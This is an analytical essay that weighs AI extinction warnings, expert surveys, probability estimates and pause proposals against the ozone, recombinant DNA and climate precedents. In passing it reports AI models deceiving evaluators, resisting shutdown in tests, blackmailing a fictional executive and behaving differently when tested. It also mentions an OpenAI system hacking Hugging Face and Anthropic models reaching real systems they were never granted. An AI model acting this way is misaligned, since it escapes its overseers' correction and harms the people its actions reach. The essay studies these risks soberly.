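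Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the results would overstate the field's concern. If everyone who did not respond would have answered below 5%, only about 7% of those invited would have given 5% or more. That extreme case is very unlikely, but a low response rate leaves a lot of room for error.

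The survey also suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind. AI Impacts asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one way the outcome could occur, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the first question. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

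Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats were not the main concern. But this question measures which worry comes first to mind. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 5% could easily answer "misinformation", because it is already happening.

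The same UCL survey found that four in ten researchers opposed developing the technology as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The two results do not establish a trend, because opposing maximum speed is different from favouring a slowdown. The newer figure also combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, and either group might have been thinking of jobs or cybercrime rather than extinction.

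Where researchers work seems to affect their views. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. They also chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress, and they talk mostly to colleagues who made the same choice.

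*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from text that includes the human debate.

### How confident the warnings are

The most widely cited warning gives no probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the experts who signed it deserve to be taken seriously, partly because many are independent of industry. But a researcher who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both have signed, so the signatures show agreement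 about the priority but not about the size of the risk.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, gave no probability either. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This put the burden of proof on developers, so someone could support the ban without thinking disaster likely, as long as they thought nobody had shown the technology to be safe.

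*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

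On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His claim was about what his colleagues thought possible, and he did not say how likely it was.

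Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

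Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without more robust alignment. He claimed only that mass death was possible, writing that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as also seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

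The numbers refer to different events, periods and conditions, though news reports often list them together. Most of the conditions below come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and from Axios. The estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the risk "ridiculously high", comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The last two rows come from mathematical models of AI policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), respectively.

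| Source of the number | Probability | Event | Period or condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | Judgement |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported | Judgement |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10 to 20% | Human extinction | None reported | Judgement |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported | Judgement |
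| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Judgement |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Judgement |
| AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None in the question | Many people's judgements |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | 75% | Irreversible loss of control | During a period of full-speed AI progress | Assumption in a worked example |
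| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 80% | Global catastrophe | If developers race | Output of a model |

None of these estimates is a measured frequency, like the crash rate of a type of aircraft. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such an estimate still has meaning, since someone who thought the risk was one in a million would not choose 10%, but the difference between 10% and 15% is not informative.

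The time period can matter more than the percentage. If the risk is constant from year to year, Hubinger's 10% over a decade works out at about 1% a year. Williams's 70% over three years works out at about 33% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1%

1 − 0.3^(1/3) ≈ 33%

The headline figures differ by a factor of seven, but the yearly risks differ by a factor of about 30. The condition Williams attached may explain part of this gap.

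The figures from models look more scientific, but they depend just as heavily on judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. When the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of H ≈ 1.39. A policy that halved the hazard would cut that probability to 50%, or cut a starting probability of 10% to about 5%. Using the formula to calculate how a policy changes the risk requires a starting probability, which someone has to supply.

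Other assumptions also affect the estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates a 6.7% probability of catastrophe if all sides keep to a 24-month pause, assuming that the fastest period of AI progress lasts 18 months. Changing that assumption to 36 months raises the estimate to 26.1%, without any new observation of an AI system.

### The case for scepticism

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. They expected a system that badly misunderstood its instructions to fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. They also thought people can control AI by limiting what systems can do, as is already done with other dangerous machinery, without first working out how to give AI the right goals.

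The incidents at Anthropic support both sides of this argument. A configuration error gave the models access to real systems that no institution had decided to grant, so slow adoption would not have prevented this. But the failures were limited, people discovered them, and Anthropic published them, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expected society to learn. Adoption can also be fast inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or governments.

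Sceptics also doubt that AI can take over research completely. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that summarised the interviews with researchers, explained that even experienced scientists cannot reliably tell in advance which ideas will transform a field. Developers can train a model on problems with known answers, but they have no such answers for which hypotheses will prove promising. Researchers who expect self-improving AI within a few years reply that progress has continued despite earlier scepticism, and point to steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

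That reply counts against the general claim that AI is about to stall. In an AAAI survey of 475 people in early 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and METR has found that progress at one leading company doubled in speed. This evidence does less to answer the narrower point about judgement, because it comes from work in which success is relatively easy to recognise. A mathematician or a computer can check a finished proof, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

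A third doubt is whether superintelligence can be defined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a critic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. This is a fair objection to detailed predictions about what such a system would do, but one can define superintelligence by its results, such as outperforming the best human experts at nearly every task, without knowing how it would achieve them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared relying on AI progress to stop in time with driving towards a cliff and assuming the car will run out of petrol.

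Some people dismissed the September warnings as marketing. Axios noted that Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and that many people saw it as either a blunder or an attempt to make the company's products seem powerful. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he had resigned. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible company. Employees who stay may still have financial reasons to believe that their work is momentous, but this affects only the weight their opinions deserve, not the experiments, which other researchers can repeat.

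### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

The largest gap in the evidence is between the misbehaviour researchers have observed and the scale of harm they warn about. A model that blackmails a fictional executive or breaks into a company's system has done something its developers did not want. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to keep pursuing a harmful course, gain the means to kill or overpower very large numbers of people, and defeat attempts to stop it. No experiment or incident has come close to demonstrating all of these together.

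People who find the warnings convincing extrapolate from current AI systems to more capable ones. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a study of American voters' opinions, summarises their argument that models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures that are manageable today would be intolerable in systems entrusted with critical infrastructure, defence or their own further development. The argument is reasonable about the stakes, since the same error does more damage in a power grid than in an email account. But it leaves open how often more capable systems would make such errors, and whether engineers would notice and correct them before they did damage.

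Researchers could get better evidence on these points without waiting for a disaster. They could run comparable tests on successive generations of models to see whether harmful behaviour becomes rarer or merely harder to detect. They could plant a hidden goal in a model and measure how reliably other teams find it. They could repeat METR's assessment every few months to learn whether the acceleration is compounding. A steady fall in misbehaviour would weaken the theory if the tests could reliably detect misbehaviour that models hide.

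The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the warnings, because they are mostly about systems more capable than today's.

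## What the three cases do and do not imply for AI warnings

Nobody can yet judge the AI warnings by their outcome, but the three older warnings have outcomes, so they are useful for checking general claims about warnings, such as that scientists need proof before they ask anyone to stop.

| | Ozone, 1974 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Climate, 1988 | AI, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Laboratory chemistry and a simple model of the atmosphere | Reasoning about possible accidents, with almost no data on harm | A temperature record and a climate model | Theory, experiments on current models, a few incidents and measurements of progress |
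| Stated confidence | Certain that chlorine destroys ozone; no probability for the consequences | Harm is possible | 99% that the warming was real; "a high degree of confidence" about its cause | Anything from no figure to 70%, for different events and periods |
| Action requested | Better estimates, then a ban on CFC sprays | A temporary halt to two kinds of experiment | Better models and observations | Anything from tools for a slowdown to a ban on superintelligence |
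| Time to agreement | About 14 years | About 3 years, on the harmlessness of the standard laboratory bacteria | 7 years, in guarded wording | None yet |
| Outcome | The hazard was real, and governments ended most production | The hazard from accidents was negligible | The warming was real, and emissions kept growing | Unknown |

The AI column is less tidy than the others because it covers several years and many people, who disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

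### Incomplete evidence does not disqualify a warning

In 1974 Molina and Rowland correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete the ozone layer, though they had no measurements of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. Anyone who rejects the AI warnings simply because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe would have had to reject their warning too.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room staff follow this rule when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases and accept that most are not. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. That rate is around one serious accident in 10 million flights, based on about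 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year.

The reasoning behind his rule is that a precaution is worthwhile if

reduction in probability × harm > cost of the precaution

If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a precaution that does as much harm as 1,000 deaths would be worthwhile even if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by only one in 8 million.

But this sum would also justify precautions against almost any story in which everyone dies. To tell good warnings from bad ones, people still have to examine the mechanism, and here the AI warnings are weaker than the ozone warning was. The chemists had laboratory measurements for most steps in their mechanism, and other scientists made some of the missing measurements within two years. AI researchers have only arguments for the later steps, in which a system overpowers the people trying to stop it. The ozone case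 is a good answer to the complaint that a warning is "only a hypothesis", but it is not evidence that the AI hypothesis is true.

### Ignorance can justify a short halt

Biologists stopped some of their experiments in 1974 because no one knew the risks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). The hazard turned out to be negligible, but halting a few kinds of experiment for seven months was still reasonable.

Pausing does not by itself reduce uncertainty, so a pause justified only by not knowing the risk gives no grounds for resuming. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research designed weakened bacteria, which gave them grounds to resume before they knew how large the hazard was. AI researchers would also need to build or learn something during a pause that justified resuming.

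In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, proposed a task of this kind. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a six-month pause during which companies and outside experts would write shared protocols to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard for six months' work. Nine days later, the institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the wider changes they wanted would take longer.

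The 1974 halt therefore gives some support to a brief pause with a definite task. It gives much less support to the 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, because that ban could last indefinitely. Supporters of an open-ended ban need positive reasons to think the danger is serious, like those the 38 scientists gave for mirror bacteria.

### Misread certainty can damage a correct warning

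Hansen was right that greenhouse warming had begun, but reporters misread his 99% figure and his remarks on the 1988 drought. Newspapers later treated another explanation of the drought as refuting his testimony.

One could draw the opposite lesson from the same events, because Hansen's 1988 testimony, along with the misreadings of it, got far more attention than much the same science had in 1987. The overstatement seems to have hurt his credibility more among climate scientists than among the public. That still matters, because politicians ask other scientists whom to believe. He would have lost far more credibility if the warming had stopped, as Carl Sagan did when his forecast about the Kuwait oil fires failed.

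Journalists have already misread at least one AI warning. A CNN story on the website of ABC11, a local station, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that employees had urged the US government to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked only for the tools to make a slowdown possible. Some people who oppose a slowdown might well support having the option.

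### Being right does not secure action

Hansen's climate warning was correct, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by about 70% since he testified. Governments acted on the ozone warning, which was also correct. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs, so the climate case is a poor guide to AI unless AI is equally hard to restrain.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, gives reasons why AI might be easier or harder to control than carbon emissions. Billions of people cause carbon emissions, whereas a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states matter for advanced AI. But people expect large benefits from AI, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels, and its developers are actively pursuing them.

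The campaigner also doubts that a disaster would prompt the necessary action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to changes on the scale of the climate problem. The essay describes a similar reaction after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People were shocked, others explained that testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards, and news coverage turned to other subjects. The Antarctic ozone hole had more effect, but by then governments had a convention to build on and manufacturers had some idea of how to make substitutes.

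### Differences that limit the comparison

**Substitutes.** Shoppers could replace a deodorant spray containing CFCs with a roll-on. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) suggested that developers replace giant AI models with more controllable systems aimed at specific global problems. Such systems might satisfy a hospital that wants help reading scans, but not a company that hopes to sell a system able to do almost any job.

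A few companies dominate advanced AI, as a few dominated CFC production. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on advanced AI for almost their entire business. Governments also see AI as a contest between countries, which they never did with CFC products such as hairspray.

Scientists could use small tests to check one step of the ozone theory with air samples, and one step of the fear that engineered bacteria could cause cancer with mice. AI researchers can run thousands of cheap tests, but only on existing models, and most of the warnings concern more capable ones. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

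The National Academy of Sciences had time to publish four estimates of ozone loss before anyone reported the Antarctic hole. If AI progress keeps accelerating, AI researchers will have less time to correct their mistakes, but they will also find out sooner whether their short-term forecasts were right.

CFCs leave the air over decades, so the ozone layer can recover even though governments acted late. A permanent loss of control over AI would, by definition, allow no recovery. Delay would therefore do more harm if the danger is real, but the irreversibility of the harm doesn't affect how likely the danger is.

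### What Katja Grace compared in 2015

Grace examined Asilomar to see whether efforts to prevent AI disasters were unrealistically ambitious. After talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, she chose six features that might make such efforts look unpromising and asked whether Asilomar had shared them. Two of the contrasts she drew between Asilomar and AI no longer hold.

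| Feature | Grace's comparison in 2015 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is new | More so for AI than for recombinant DNA | Still true |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | Leading biologists led the response in 1974; AI researchers rarely led theirs | No longer a contrast |
| The prediction is complex | Both were speculative | Still speculative, though experiments now test some steps |
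| The response helps only if the danger is real | Mostly true of Asilomar, apart from better laboratory safety; mixed for AI | Still mixed |
| There is little feedback on whether the response works | True of both | Less true of AI, because researchers can test each new model |
| Action starts at least 15 years before the expected harm | True of most AI work but not of Asilomar | No longer a contrast |

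Leading AI researchers now give many of the warnings themselves. Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Grace thought Asilomar differed from AI work most in its timing, because the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do. That difference has narrowed, since many AI researchers now worry about the next ten years or less, and some of the misbehaviour they cite comes from models that companies have already released.

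Both changes make the AI warnings more like the 1974 warning, but Berg and his colleagues stopped the experiments they were worried about, while Amodei and many of the other signatories are still building more powerful AI. Continuing to build it can be consistent with warning about it, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But it is weaker evidence of conviction than giving something up, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned.

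Grace also reported that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer had all noticed that biologists tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Coxon accused Anthropic of something similar when he wrote that it saw itself as the only responsible company.

### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar itself. Blue and Hogan put attendance at more than 1,000 in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). But IIIM, a research institute whose director took part, counted 150, which is more plausible for an invitation-only meeting. The guests included Elon Musk and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis.

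The participants produced 23 principles. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, the organisers kept a principle only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it. This rule probably favoured wording that few people could object to. The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself, without naming any.

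The biologists of 1975 had been much more specific, and the NIH soon made rules like theirs a condition of its funding. An AI company could endorse all 23 principles without changing anything it did. The principles influenced later statements of AI ethics, as Blue and Hogan acknowledge, but did not prevent the competition that the fifth was meant to restrain.

### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's next attempt was closer to the Berg letter. On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. When asked for a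 precedent, the institute cited the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA.

The companies did not pause, and a year later Aguirre wrote that "if anything they have sped up". Musk, who supported the letter, said that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies either, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

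The letter may have had more effect on public debate. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), it made people more comfortable expressing deep fears about AI. Aguirre also pointed to new government action over the following year, including an American executive order and the European Union's AI Act. The letter could have played only a limited part in the AI Act, because the European Commission had already proposed it in 2021.

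### Why biologists stopped and AI companies did not

*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. The invented numbers below show how much one company values each outcome.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
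| Company pauses | 4 | 1 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

The company does better by pausing if its rival pauses (4 against 3) and by continuing if its rival continues (2 against 1). Both would prefer a joint pause, but each has to be sure the other will pause. The Future of Life Institute thought the real companies were in this position. If so, a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough. But if getting ahead while the rival pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, the company does better by continuing no matter what the rival does. A pause would then need penalties as well as inspections.

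Biologists had less to gain from ignoring the 1974 moratorium than AI companies had from ignoring the pause proposed in 2023. Berg and his colleagues had kept their list of experiments to defer short, partly so that others would accept it, and researchers could work on something else in the meantime. The 2023 pause would have stopped AI companies from developing their next main product.

Social pressure was also stronger among the biologists. The people who asked for the halt were leaders of the field and would have to stop some of their own experiments. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thought made voluntary agreement easier. Anyone who ignored the request would eventually have wanted to publish the results. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter with advice from AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but could not stop any company's work by stopping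 their own.

Funding probably mattered less to the moratorium itself than one might expect. The NIH paid for most of the biologists' research and could enforce its later guidelines, but Grace pointed out that everyone observed the moratorium even though nobody enforced it.

An older case looks more like the AI race. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe how the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission because he feared it would help Germany build a bomb. Some refused, and he had no way to compel them. When American papers on fission later became scarce, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov saw this as confirmation of his suspicions and pressed his government harder to take the subject seriously. The parallel is imperfect because Szilard wanted to restrict publication, not research. Still, the case suggests that a voluntary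 halt is fragile when people fear a rival, and that a partial halt can alert the rival.

### Criticism of the Asilomar model

Blue and Hogan think AI researchers should not have copied Asilomar at all. They make three complaints about the 2017 principles and the process around them:

- The institute used them to promote longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future, and so drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance.
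- The public had little say, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent.
- The process let people with a financial stake in AI shape the rules for it.

The complaint about financial interests is the most convincing. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists at public institutions had to act early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". Companies already employed many of the leading AI researchers by 2017. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on safety. The institute campaigns for regulation and is not neutral, but the finding fits Berg's warning.

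The complaint about longtermism is less convincing today. A researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone within ten years can be worried without caring about the distant future. Price also rejected the choice between present and future harms, since good regulation has to deal with both. The 2023 letter called for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm, as well as self-regulation.

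Aidinoff and Kaiser agree that experts cannot police themselves, but they see Asilomar as a small part of a larger process that involved the public. The citizens' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, added a standing biohazards committee and laboratory inspections to the federal rules. Residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton and other cities held similar debates. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. It might have done so anyway, because Harvard and MIT are there, but the extra rules clearly did not drive the research away.

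### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

Critics say AI researchers have raised false alarms, since companies keep releasing more powerful models and no catastrophe has followed. Nobody paused development in 2023, so a pause cannot explain the lack of disaster. The years since then count against predictions that the next generation of models would be catastrophic.

The 2023 letter made no such prediction. Its signatories asked developers to wait until they could be confident that more powerful systems were safe, and a request like that can be sensible even if the systems turn out to be harmless. Other supposed false alarms were about different dangers. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, for example, because it was worried about misuse such as misinformation, not extinction.

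Grace drew a similar distinction for recombinant DNA. She thought scientists should not lose credit merely for advising caution, because many of them had never considered disaster likely. But she added that people who thought the risk was even lower had forecast better. The same standard should apply to AI researchers who give probabilities.

Some proposals for precaution have still made the charge easier to believe. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that some released models had already passed. Climate campaigners had a similar problem with the 1.5°C limit. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to see it as a cliff edge, though the science never supported that. When warming in 2024 exceeded the limit, campaigners had to explain that they had not already lost.

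Several AI forecasts will soon be open to a fair test. One is Marcus Williams's 70% chance of extinction by September 2029, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Suppose those conditions hold and people are still here then. Someone who had found his forecast and one of 5% equally credible should then favour the lower one by about three to one:

0.95 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.2

Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade is much harder to test. If people are still here in 2036, that would, by the same calculation, favour a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1.
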